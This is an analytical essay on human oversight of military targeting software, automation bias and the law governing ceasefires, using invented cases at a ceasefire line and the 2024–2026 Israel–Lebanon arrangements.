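# Human Oversight of Military Decision-Support Systems and Automation Bias under Ceasefire Rules

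## Decision-support systems, human oversight and automation bias

A military decision-support system is software that collects, sorts or interprets data and gives a person information or a recommendation, while the person formally decides. Armies use such software for supply and maintenance as well as for fighting. Its most disputed use is in targeting, where the output may be a target recommendation, which proposes a person, object or place to attack. US military leaders have repeatedly promised that a human will still make the final decision on any strike, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (the "kill chain" is the process of identifying a target and striking it). The value of that promise depends on what the person does with the recommendation. A ceasefire makes human oversight harder in one respect, because it suspends the fighting without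 by itself ending the armed conflict. The sensors, software and weapons can stay in place, while the occasions on which anyone may fire become much rarer.

In an invented case, two armies have stopped fighting and pulled back from an agreed line. At dusk a camera on a mast picks up two people walking towards the line, one of them with something long on his shoulder. Software marks them as a probable armed team, shows a confidence of 87 per cent, and recommends a strike by a drone that is already overhead. In about a minute the two will reach a row of houses and the camera will lose them. The officer on duty can approve or refuse the strike, but her orders let her fire only at people who are about to attack. The long object may be a rocket launcher or, since there are fields on both sides of the line, an irrigation pipe.

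### From sensor to strike

Before the officer's minute begins, other people have already chosen where to put the mast and which pictures to use in training the software to recognize armed men. Someone has also set the score at which a shape on the video triggers an alert, or left it at the manufacturer's default. A low threshold flags many shepherds, and raising it to avoid this means that some attackers will pass unmarked.

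Armies have used decision-support software for decades, and it does not have to involve machine learning. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a simple formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always gives the same output, and an officer who doubted the result could redo the calculation. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large bodies of data, and it is often hard for anyone to follow how they get from input to output. The officer at the line has one of these newer systems, so she can look at the video herself but has no simple calculation to redo.

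The officer's screen combines three kinds of output. "Two people, one long object" is a description, "armed team, about to attack" is a prediction, and "strike with the drone" is a prescription. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort decision-support systems by these functions, while noting that many systems perform more than one. The distinction helps the officer because she can accept the description, doubt the prediction, and therefore refuse the prescription. This is harder when the screen shows only a red box and a button.

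Besides pressing the button, she can use the minute to call up the raw video, turn the drone's camera on the pair for another angle, radio a patrol, or telephone a liaison officer on the other side if the ceasefire provides for one. She can also let the minute run out, which has the same effect as refusing. If she approves, only some weapons allow an operator to break off the attack on the way. Afterwards someone assesses the result, perhaps with software again, and the assessment feeds into the next round of decisions.

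*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun 2025) condenses published military doctrine into a four-phase cycle: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the attack. The phases overlap and feed back into one another. Decision-support systems can be used in any of them, though Blanchard and Bruun think their use in setting goals is probably still more aspirational than real. A decision to use force can therefore begin well before anyone is asked to approve a strike. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate, from the work of the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. If that estimate is even roughly right, an officer who reviews only the last step reviews a small part of the reasoning.

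Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by a group that campaigns on civilian harm, follows a fictional strike through this process. An analyst receives an intercepted text message containing the words "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable, so the machine translation stands. A scoring system then rates the phone's registered owner at seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy force, and seven is the cut-off. Procedure requires the analyst to review the evidence behind the score, but the analyst has only three minutes and reviews only part of it before confirming. The story illustrates how a deadline can defeat a review requirement that is still in force, but it does not show how often this happens.

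### Decision support and autonomous weapons

If the drone fired on the software's output without the officer's involvement, the equipment would be an autonomous weapon rather than a decision-support system. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines the term in nearly the same words. It also defines a subclass, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which attacks on its own while an operator watches and can stop the engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Academic writers more often speak of a human "on the loop" (roughly the supervised case) or "in the loop" (roughly the semi-autonomous one).

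Blanchard and Bruun distinguish decision-support systems, which do not carry out attacks themselves, from autonomous weapons by how a mistake leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a farmer for a fighter, it fires at the farmer unless something prevents the attack. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it, so any protection the person adds comes at that step.

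The same machine can fall on either side of the distinction, depending at least as much on its settings and orders as on its engineering. The Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a similar example, Anduril's Altius drones. They can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each attack.

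The definition of target selection raises a further difficulty, which matters more for the officer at the line. The Department of Defense lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify potential targets and cue them to the operator, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select. But it also defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement. Here, the software identified the two people and the officer pressed a key. If she looked and judged for herself, it seems fair to say that she selected them. If she pressed the key because the box was red, the paperwork will still show a selection by an operator, but it is hard to say what she contributed to it. Blanchard and Bruun describe how this can lead to a force using its decision-support system as a de facto autonomous weapon, with operators passively approving its recommendations.

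The US directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that phrase has no agreed definition. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, counts three such phrases among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same body of law. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it seems to exclude a program that draws up target lists on a computer with no link to a weapon, although the law of war still binds whoever acts on the list. In 2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

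### Automation bias and related errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who nearly always follows advice that is nearly always right has not, on that evidence alone, done anything wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public, follows earlier research in dividing the mistakes caused by automation bias into errors of commission and omission.

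A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. The officer commits one by approving the strike because of the 87 per cent figure, when anyone who watched the video for ten seconds could tell that the object is an irrigation pipe.

An omission error is failing to act or notice because the system gave no alert. Suppose the two people do have a launcher and the software misses them. The officer has come to assume that the line is quiet when there are no alerts, so she does not look at the video. Or suppose that nobody has loaded the ceasefire map into the software. The two are in a zone where her orders forbid any fire without a higher commander's consent, but no warning appears and she does not think to check. This second error is specific to ceasefires, or at least to situations where the rules have just changed, and better image recognition would not prevent it.

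Algorithm aversion is the rejection of automated advice that is at least as good as the alternative. It can lead an officer to hold fire, but it can also lead her to order a strike when the software's advice is to hold fire. Suppose the software correctly classifies an object as a pipe, and an officer who lost two soldiers on the same road a month ago overrules it and orders the strike. Kahn and colleagues point out that aversion is more than the reverse of automation bias. Somebody who relies heavily on the software cannot also be averse to it, but somebody free of automation bias is not necessarily averse and may be using the software well.

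Using a decision-support system well requires calibrated reliance, which means following its advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. To do that, the officer needs some idea of how often a flag like this one is correct, which she cannot necessarily learn from the confidence figure on the screen. How often such flags are correct depends partly on the base rate, which is the proportion of all the cases the system examines that contain what it is looking for.

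When attackers make up a smaller share of the people approaching the line, a much smaller share of the software's flags can be right. In a hypothetical example, the software flags 90 per cent of approaching attackers and 5 per cent of everyone else. During the fighting, 300 of every 1,000 people who approached were attackers. The software flagged 270 of them and 35 of the other 700, so nearly nine flags in ten were right. Under the ceasefire, the farmers have come back, and only 10 people in 1,000 are attackers. The software now flags 9 of those and about 50 others, so roughly one flag in seven is right.

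Nothing has gone wrong with the software; on both of those measures it is exactly as accurate as before. Yet an officer who trusted it just as much as it deserved during the war, and who carries the habit into the ceasefire, now over-relies on it badly. The error rates may not hold steady either. Blanchard and Bruun list among the known limits of AI systems a proneness to fail in environments other than those their builders had in mind, and footage from the fighting may contain very few men carrying pipes. (That last step is an inference from the general weakness, not a measurement taken at a ceasefire line.)

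### What the power to refuse leaves open

Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, question, reject or stop what a system recommends or does. A refuse button lets an officer reject a recommendation, but it does much less to help the officer understand or question it. Understanding and questioning are also harder for others to observe than rejection.

To assess oversight, we need to know how officers would treat bad advice, and a record of their responses to good advice doesn't show this. Suppose two officers each receive a correct flag of a real launcher and an imminent threat. The first enlarges the video, makes out the launcher, checks the map and approves the strike after fifty seconds. The second glances at the red box and approves after four. The log records two approvals, and neither officer has made an error. But the second officer would also have approved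 a strike on a man carrying a pipe if the system had flagged him.

A high approval rate is hard to interpret, because a unit that approves 95 per cent of its recommendations may have excellent software or inattentive officers. Refusals are also weak evidence, since an officer who rejected one flag in ten at random would appear more careful without exercising any more judgement. Assessing oversight requires cases in which the advice was wrong, and some way of finding out how people responded to it. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that having a human "in" or "on" the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement, and they report a continuing worry that decision-makers will become "rubber stamps".

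Time is the most obvious constraint on the officer, and armies want these systems partly for their speed. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, describes one such tool. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing that September warned that such targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it.

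Software that sorts information quickly could also leave people more time for judgement. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command, told Task & Purpose that his analysts had often left a great deal of information "on the floor" because there were too few of them to process it. Commanders decide whether any time saved goes to thinking about each strike or to carrying out more strikes.

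Legislators have begun to specify what supervision should include. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a framework, approved by the panel in 2026, that includes a means for operators to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. These are mostly properties of the equipment. They would make a careful review possible, and the records might let an investigator reconstruct a bad decision afterwards, but an officer who had all of them could still approve a target in four seconds.

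The officer's minute raises two questions. The first is whether complying with a ceasefire and the law of war requires human judgement at all, or whether accurate enough software could do as well. This is largely a matter for legal and philosophical argument. The second is whether the people who work with these systems exercise the judgement assigned to them. They may seldom do so, even if the rules require it. This question is empirical, and Kahn and colleagues note how little behavioural research there is on automation bias in military settings. There is even less on automation bias under ceasefire rules, so most of what we can say about the officer at the line has to be inferred from studies of people doing other tasks.

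## What a ceasefire and the law of war require of a commander

The officer at the line may fire only at people who are about to attack. A month earlier, during the fighting, she could lawfully have ordered a strike on an enemy soldier asleep in his trench. Neither his status as a soldier nor jus in bello, the law on conduct in armed conflict, has changed since then. But the two armies have agreed to stop fighting, and her superiors have turned that agreement into orders, so what she may do now depends on the ceasefire and those orders as well as the law of war.

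### Ceasefire, truce and armistice

Lawyers and diplomats use the terms for a halt in fighting inconsistently. *'Not dead but sleeping'* (Sosnowski, 2020) describes truce and armistice as historical synonyms, to which negotiators have added "humanitarian pause", "de-escalation" and "windows of silence" without agreeing whether the new names mean anything different.

The Hague Regulations of 1907, which contain the main treaty rules on armistices, use the term for a suspension of fighting in the middle of a war. Levie (1956), in *The Nature and Scope of the Armistice Agreement*, treats an armistice as a contract that stops the fighting but leaves the state of war in place. He cites the case of Suarez, a French newspaperman charged with communicating with the enemy during the German occupation. Suarez argued that Germans were no longer the enemy after the armistice of June 1940. In November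 1944 the French Court of Cassation rejected the argument, and a firing squad executed him.

According to Kepczynska and Zolyniak (2025), in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, "ceasefire" took over that older meaning after the Second World War, while "armistice" came to mean an agreement that ends a war without fully restoring peace. In this usage, a party to an armistice has given up the right to resume fighting, but a party to a ceasefire has not. They therefore apply the Hague rules on armistices to modern ceasefires, though they note that the US Defense Department's law of war manual treats the two words as more or less interchangeable. The American Red Cross fact sheet *Ceasefires and IHL* (2025) uses different definitions, under which a ceasefire is binding, a truce is not, an armistice may be either, and all of them are temporary. A commander can therefore learn very little from an agreement's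 title about what it allows.

The law of war (jus in bello) continues to apply during a ceasefire, whatever the agreement is called, because its application depends on the facts on the ground. Jourdan (2025) explains in *The Impact of a Ceasefire on the Applicability of International Humanitarian Law* that in wars between states the treaties apply until the "general close of military operations", which requires an end to warlike troop movements as well as to shooting. In a conflict with an armed group, the International Committee of the Red Cross considers that the law applies until there is a lasting end to armed confrontations, with no real risk that they will resume. Two armies that have stopped firing but still watch each other across a line do not meet either test.

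Jourdan applied this to Lebanon in January 2025, two months into a ceasefire with Israel. Lebanon had reported more than 816 attacks by land and air, and Israel had announced that its troops would stay past the agreed withdrawal date. The law of war therefore still bound everyone involved. If it lapsed whenever a ceasefire was signed, prisoners would lose their protection on the day the fighting stopped. The law might also not cover the first strikes after a ceasefire broke down, since violence between a state and an armed group counts as an armed conflict only above a certain intensity.

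### The Hague articles on armistices

The Regulations, an annex to the *Convention (IV) Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907), cover armistices in six short articles.

Under Article 36, an armistice suspends military operations by mutual agreement. If the parties have set no end date, either may resume operations at any time, provided it warns the enemy within the time they agreed. A Greek–Turkish armistice of 1897, for example, required 24 hours' notice, and one in the American Civil War required 48. Levie doubts that the article helps much, because it relies on the terms of the armistice, and a rule is most needed when those terms don't cover notice. He argues that custom still requires notice in that case, as a matter of good faith.

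Under Article 37, a general armistice stops the fighting everywhere, while a local one stops it only between certain units and within a fixed radius. An officer with a long-range drone under a local armistice therefore has to know where the radius ends.

Article 38 requires official and timely notice to the authorities and the troops. Hostilities stop as soon as notice arrives, or on a date the parties have fixed. Levie describes a dispute over an ambiguous 1898 protocol between the United States and Spain, which suspended hostilities on signature but also told each government to notify its commanders as soon as possible. Spain held that the suspension began at signature, and the United States that it began when the commanders heard of it. The validity of Manila's capitulation depended on which reading was correct. Levie thought that modern communications should end such delays. Notice can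 now reach the officer in seconds, but her targeting software also has to be updated with the new rules.

Article 39 leaves the parties to decide what contact to allow with and between the inhabitants of the two sides. If they decide nothing, each side keeps its wartime right to control movement across the lines, according to the US Army manuals that Levie quotes. A farmer who crosses may therefore be breaking a rule, but this does not make him a lawful target.

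Under Article 40, a serious violation by one party gives the other the right to denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting immediately. Levie adopts an earlier scholar's summary that a minor violation gives no right to denounce, and that after a serious one the injured party must give notice before fighting again unless the case is urgent. The Regulations define neither "serious" nor "urgency", and Levie suggested that parties list in advance the provisions whose violation would qualify.

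An older dispute concerns what counts as a violation. One school held that during an armistice neither side may do anything the enemy would have wanted to prevent, and could have prevented, had the fighting continued. The other held that each side may do whatever the terms do not expressly forbid, and Levie considered this the modern rule. If a camera at the line picked up enemy soldiers deepening a trench, the first school would call this a violation, while the second would do so only if the terms expressly banned digging. Software can detect the digging, but someone still has to check the agreement before reporting a breach.

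Article 41 provides a weaker remedy when private persons violate the terms on their own initiative. The injured party may demand that the other side punish them and, if necessary, pay compensation, but it may not treat the armistice as over. The US Army once excluded soldiers from "private persons", but its 1956 manual included any soldier who acts on his own responsibility. Levie supports this reading because he thinks the article separates official acts from unofficial ones. The manual also allows the injured side to infer official consent if the other side persistently fails to punish offenders. So when an enemy soldier shoots across the line, the lawful response depends partly on whether anybody ordered him to, and camera footage cannot show that.

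### Conflicts with armed groups

The 1907 Convention applies only when every belligerent is a state that has joined it. *The Suspension of Hostilities in the Israel-Hezbollah Armed Conflict* (2024), from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, points out that the armistice articles also reflect customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined. The Convention's limit therefore hardly matters any more in wars between states. For a war between a state and an armed group, the paper argues that the articles apply by analogy, since they serve the same purpose. That seems sensible, but it is one expert's view, and according to the American Red Cross sheet, the law of war does not specifically govern ceasefires.

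The law is firmer on how the parties must treat people. Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 binds armed groups as well as states. It requires them to treat humanely everyone who takes no active part in the fighting, including fighters who have laid down their arms or been put out of action by wounds. Customary rules on targeting also apply.

Common Article 3 also encourages the parties to make special agreements, and Sosnowski gives examples from ceasefires. In 2002 the Angolan government and the rebel movement UNITA promised not to attack civilians, move them by force or destroy property. The same year, the Sri Lankan government and the Tamil Tigers promised not to use torture or intimidation. Such clauses mostly repeat existing duties, but they give outsiders a signed promise to cite when they complain.

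### Is it unlawful to break a ceasefire?

The American Red Cross sheet calls a ceasefire binding but says that resuming hostilities in violation of one is not, by itself, a violation of international law. Kepczynska and Zolyniak make the narrower claim that a breach does not violate the law of armed conflict, because a state of war still exists. They conclude that the victim gains no right of reprisal, which would allow it to break the law of war, as a last resort, to deter further breaches.

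Sosnowski reports a similar consensus among scholars but thinks it fits poorly with how these agreements are made, since the parties bargain over the wording, often with a mediator, and then sign. According to a practical handbook for drafters that she cites, a ceasefire's legal force depends on whether it is a treaty, whether it forms part of a signed written document, how precise its duties are, and whether a third party can interpret or enforce it. Levie regards an armistice as a contract, which is closer to the view that ceasefires are binding. A ceasefire that the UN Security Council orders under its mandatory powers binds states in any case.

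The Hague text only partly supports the Red Cross sheet. Article 36 permits a state to end an open-ended ceasefire after giving the agreed warning. But a state that attacks another without warning, when the other has committed no serious violation, ignores a condition in the Regulations, and Article 3 of the Convention makes a state that violates them liable to pay compensation. It is hard to see how such an attack between states could be lawful. The answer is less certain for an armed group, because the argument then rests on the analogy.

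Another dispute concerns the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization. Olivia Flasch, in the Lieber Institute's *Revisiting Application of Jus ad Bellum during an Ongoing International Armed Conflict* (2026), describes a traditional view that these rules govern the start of a war and then stop applying until it ends, so strikes after a lull would need no new justification. Her opponents reply that an armed conflict can persist in law for years without any fighting, and that the traditional view would let the parties attack each other at random throughout that time. A commentary from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law criticizes the use of the traditional reasoning to claim that Israel's attack on Iran was not a prohibited first use of force because the two were already in an armed conflict.

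Flasch defends the traditional view partly on practical grounds. If the Charter governed individual strikes, commanders would have to decide before each one whether their state was acting in lawful self-defence, a political question they often lack the information to answer. She also asks how long a pause would have to last before the question arose again, and whether Russia's three-week halt after the fall of Luhansk in July 2022 would have been long enough. Her worry about commanders is serious, but a government could address much of it by deciding the question itself and putting the answer into orders.

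### Rules that apply to every attack

Some duties bind the officer equally in open war and during a ceasefire. The fullest modern statement of them is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel have not joined it but accept its basic principles on targeting as customary law.

Distinction requires an attacker to target only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and under the Protocol an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. If the officer has looked properly and still can't tell whether someone has a launcher or a pipe, she must treat the person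 as a civilian.

Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for weighing one against the other. A ceasefire can change both, so a strike that was proportionate in the last week of the war may no longer be so a month later. People move back into the houses near the line, and killing one soldier may achieve less when nobody is advancing.

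Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take beforehand. They include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. The attacker must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Article 26 of the 1907 Regulations already required a commander to try to warn the authorities before a bombardment, except in an assault. What is feasible depends on the time and equipment available. The officer has a minute and a drone with a camera, so she can feasibly look from a second angle.

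Finally, nobody may attack a person who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Article 23 of the Regulations forbids killing or wounding an enemy who has surrendered after laying down his arms or losing his means of defence, and it forbids declaring that there will be no survivors. The Protocol extends the protection to anyone incapacitated by wounds or sickness, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. If the officer's first shot leaves the man with the launcher lying still and badly hurt, she may not fire at him again.

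Commanders also have duties after an attack. Ney (2020) explains in *Brief Overview of the Law of War* that a US commander must report an incident when credible information suggests a possible violation, and need not first establish that one occurred.

### Hostile act and hostile intent

Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force. They may be stricter than the law but never looser. Someone like the officer, who has probably never seen the ceasefire agreement, learns its terms through these rules.

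During full-scale fighting, the authorities can declare an enemy force hostile. Under the US standing rules of engagement, troops may then attack members of that force without waiting for a threat. A straightforward way to turn a ceasefire into orders is to withdraw the declaration. Troops may then fire only in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, so they must look at what a person is doing.

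The US rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that those forces have orders to protect. Force that directly obstructs their mission also counts. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. Under these rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous, which gives commanders considerable discretion. Other armies have their own definitions, and they usually keep the detailed orders for an operation secret.

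A rocket fired at the officer's post is plainly a hostile act. If one of the two people at the line kneels, puts a launcher on his shoulder and points it at the post, almost anyone would recognize hostile intent. It is harder to say when he is only carrying the launcher towards the houses. He may be about to fire it, or he may be taking it to a store, which the ceasefire might forbid without permitting anyone to shoot him. The camera records an object, a posture and a direction, and somebody or something has to infer the intent from these. The software's 87 per cent may measure how closely the object resembles a launcher, which is different from the probability of an attack. (Whether a human being has to make this inference is a separate argument.)

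Orders can also divide the decision between ranks. In the invented case, the officer might have authority to fire at someone who is aiming a weapon, but need her brigade commander's consent to strike an armed team that is still moving and her government's approval to strike deep in the other side's territory. To explain the need for government approval, Flasch quotes the legal scholar J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, who writes that no member of the forces of any rank may decide on self-defence on behalf of the nation without explicit authorization from the national authorities. "Self-defence" can therefore have a much narrower meaning in the officer's orders than in a treaty.

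### The November 2024 arrangement between Israel and Lebanon

On 27 November 2024 a ceasefire halted most of the fighting between Israel and Hezbollah, the armed movement based in Lebanon. De Rivière and Thomas-Greenfield (2024), in *Letter dated 29 November 2024*, sent the ceasefire text to the UN Security Council on behalf of France and the United States. The text announces what those two governments understood Israel and Lebanon to have accepted. Lebanon would prevent Hezbollah and other armed groups from operating against Israel, and Israel would carry out no "offensive military operations" against Lebanese targets. A separate paragraph preserved both states' right of self-defence, consistent with international law. Israel and Lebanon would report alleged violations to the UN peacekeeping force in Lebanon and to a US-chaired committee.

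The Lieber Institute's 2024 analysis concludes that this text did not legally bind Israel or Lebanon, mainly because nothing in it clearly shows that they meant to create a legal duty. It also uses "commitments" instead of obligations and "will" instead of "shall", and neither state signed it. Hezbollah was not a party, but its leader spoke publicly of a ceasefire and both sides largely stopped fighting. The analysis infers from this that there was a second, implicit ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah. That ceasefire would have some legal force. The Hague articles would apply to it by analogy, and its core terms would come from the announcement.

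Whether an attack breaches the ceasefire depends on who carried it out. A Hezbollah rocket would not by itself put Lebanon in breach, as long as Lebanon was making a good-faith effort to stop such attacks. An Israeli strike would be a breach if it was offensive. Under this analysis, any significant offensive use of force between Israel and Hezbollah would be a serious violation, which would let the other side denounce the ceasefire.

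So the rule depends mostly on what "offensive" means, and the analysis defines its opposite, "defensive", in two ways. At the tactical level, a defensive operation counters an attack that is under way or imminent, while an offensive one mainly aims to weaken the enemy. But the self-defence paragraph also refers to the broader right under the UN Charter. According to the analysis, if Hezbollah used the pause to rebuild its stock of rockets, Israel could strike them as part of its defence against a continuing campaign. Yet destroying stored rockets looks very much like weakening the enemy. An officer who had only the tactical definition would hold fire, while one whose government had adopted the broader reading might have orders to strike.

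According to the analysis, however, neither the arrangement nor international law allowed Israel to use force merely to enforce Lebanon's promises. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had said that Israel was enforcing the ceasefire "with an iron fist" and acting against every violation, no matter how minor. In the first week, Hezbollah launched two projectiles towards Shebaa Farms, a disputed area under Israeli control, and described them as a defensive warning after repeated Israeli violations. Netanyahu called the launch a serious violation, and Israel struck more than 20 targets.

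The arrangement did not last. Israel began heavy air strikes on Lebanon on 2 March 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu ateşkese rağmen Lübnan'ın güneyine saldırılarını sürdürdü*, and a new ceasefire followed in April. The new agreement, reproduced in L'Orient Today's *Full text of the cease-fire agreement between Lebanon and Israel* (2026), lets Israel act in self-defence at any time against "planned, imminent, or ongoing attacks" but has no matching clause for Lebanon. Including "planned" attacks greatly widens this permission, since a group can plan an attack months before it becomes imminent.

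In June the two states signed a framework for peace talks (reproduced in Center for Israel Education, 2026). It reaffirms both states' right of self-defence in the language of the UN Charter but does not expressly withdraw the April clause. It also uses the phrase "hostile intent" to describe the general aims of armed groups in Lebanon. A soldier who read the phrase as a term from the rules of engagement could conclude that every member of those groups was a target at all times.

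*The Israel-Lebanon Framework Agreement* (Just Security, 2026) calls the framework an interim pact and reports that by late July the Lebanese army was accusing Israel of obstructing its deployment. In September, Israel's foreign ministry listed weapons storage, command centres and drone attacks as Hezbollah's violations, according to *Israel accuses Hezbollah of repeatedly violating ceasefire agreement* (Naharnet, 2026). *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut* (Arab News, 2026) notes that Lebanese media were still reporting Israeli strikes as breaches at the end of November.

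### Two tests for a strike

Before approving a strike under a ceasefire, a commander must determine that the law of war allows an attack on the target and that the ceasefire permits force at that time. The table applies these two tests to invented cases at the officer's line, assuming that her ceasefire permits force only against attacks that are under way or imminent.

| Case | Does the law of war allow an attack on this target? | Does the ceasefire permit force now? |
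|---|---|---|
| An enemy soldier aims a launcher at the officer's post | Yes | Yes |
| An enemy soldier deepens a trench on his own side of the line | Yes | No |
| A farmer carries an irrigation pipe towards the houses | No | No |
| An attacker lies badly wounded while the rest of his team keeps firing | No | Yes, against those still firing |
| Rockets sit in an isolated store, and nobody is preparing to launch them | Yes | No |

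The soldier digging in the trench wears a uniform, there are no civilians near him, and the software has identified him correctly. He is still a lawful target, and in open war the officer could have ordered the strike. But this ceasefire does not allow her to kill him, because he is not attacking anyone or about to do so.

Even with the same drone footage and software output, whether a strike on the rocket store would be allowed depends on the wording of the ceasefire. Under the tactical reading of the 2024 arrangement, the strike would be an offensive operation, but under the broader reading it might be self-defence. Under the April 2026 clause, Israel could argue that the rockets were part of a planned attack.

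The consequences of a wrong decision differ too. If the officer knowingly kills the farmer, she commits a war crime. If she kills the soldier in the trench, she disobeys her orders and breaks the ceasefire, and the other side may claim a serious violation under Article 40. Her government could reply that she acted on her own initiative, in which case Article 41 entitles the other side only to demand her punishment and perhaps compensation. This would be much harder to argue if the army's software had recommended the strike and she had approved it through the normal procedure.

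## The argument that compliance depends on human judgement

Many lawyers, campaigners and governments believe that an armed force can obey the law of war only if people judge its attacks. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) describes wide agreement among policymakers and scholars that some human judgement is necessary, but calls the agreement weak, because it is often unclear what they have agreed to in practice. It helps to set out the steps of the argument:

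1. The rules on attacks use terms, such as "excessive" and "feasible", that someone has to evaluate in the circumstances of each case.
2. The law addresses the duty to apply these rules to people.
3. A statistical output, such as a probability or a casualty estimate, does not perform the evaluation.
4. So a person must perform it.

If the argument is sound, an officer who approves a strike only because the software recommends it has not exercised the judgement the law requires, even if the target turns out to be lawful.

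### Three versions of the argument

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in armed conflict, bases its argument mainly on who is responsible for judging whether an attack is lawful. Its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* says that the people who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack must make that judgement and remain accountable for it, and that software may inform the judgement but must not replace it. The ICRC doesn't object to the tools. It notes that some armies already compute expected civilian casualties and treat the result as one source among several, and it suggests building software to recognize protective emblems or warn troops that civilians are nearby.

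A companion paper, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, does not address decision-support systems but gives fuller reasons. States and armed groups are abstract entities, so the rules can operate only through human decisions. The treaty duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The definitions of a combatant and a military objective also require assessments, based partly on values, that "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula".

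In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) applies the argument to the rule against excessive civilian harm. She sees decision-support software as the latest step in a long trend of turning legal and ethical judgements into numbers. Her other examples include blast-radius calculations, casualty-estimation models and the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needs a superior's approval.

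Suppose the cut-off is three, and the software expects a strike to kill two civilians. The commander does not need to ask anyone for approval and can easily assume the strike is proportionate, even though the cut-off does not account for what the strike would achieve. Two deaths might be lawful if the target is a battery shelling a town, but plainly excessive if it is a single sentry. Dorsey worries that commanders who work with such figures will do less and less of the weighing themselves, and will make decisions that an algorithm appears to justify but that are unlawful.

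An estimate of two deaths is still more useful than no estimate, and Dorsey acknowledges that these tools can help to protect civilians. She objects to commanders who consider nothing beyond the estimate, so her argument is partly a prediction about how people behave.

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded a campaign against autonomous weapons, puts more weight on the conditions under which people decide. Its briefing for UN talks in June 2026, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, says that the law presupposes a decision-maker with the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgement. If an operator cannot see how unreliable an inference is, she applies the law to a picture of the situation that she cannot test. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, makes the related point that the software does not change the rules but shapes what commanders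 can foresee, compare and justify before an attack.

Human Rights Watch also argues that an army may not choose a fast method of attack and then claim it had no time for precautions. The officer at the line has a minute because the two people will soon reach the houses, so her army could reasonably cite that limit. It could not if her superiors had caused the limit by giving her sixty alerts an hour to clear. The organization wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards.

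### Extending the argument to ceasefires

All three versions concern jus in bello, although Human Rights Watch adds human rights law. Applying them to ceasefires is an inference, and it works better for some questions than others.

In another invented incident at the officer's line, a single mortar bomb lands at night in an empty field behind her post. A radar traces its path back to an orchard on the other side. The software reports a ceasefire violation by the opposing army, with 94 per cent confidence, and recommends a strike on the orchard.

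The Hague rules do not say what makes a violation serious enough to end an armistice. One bomb that hurts nobody, after three quiet months, seems minor. The same bomb might be serious if it was the tenth that week or fell during a prisoner exchange. Whoever decides needs a view of what the ceasefire is for and how much disorder it can withstand. This resembles the weighing in a proportionality assessment, so the argument applies well here too.

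Urgency depends partly on what is likely to happen next. Software monitoring the orchard might predict better than the officer whether the crew is about to fire again. But a forecast cannot determine how likely and how harmful a second bomb must be before her side may shoot back without first giving a warning or telephoning the other side.

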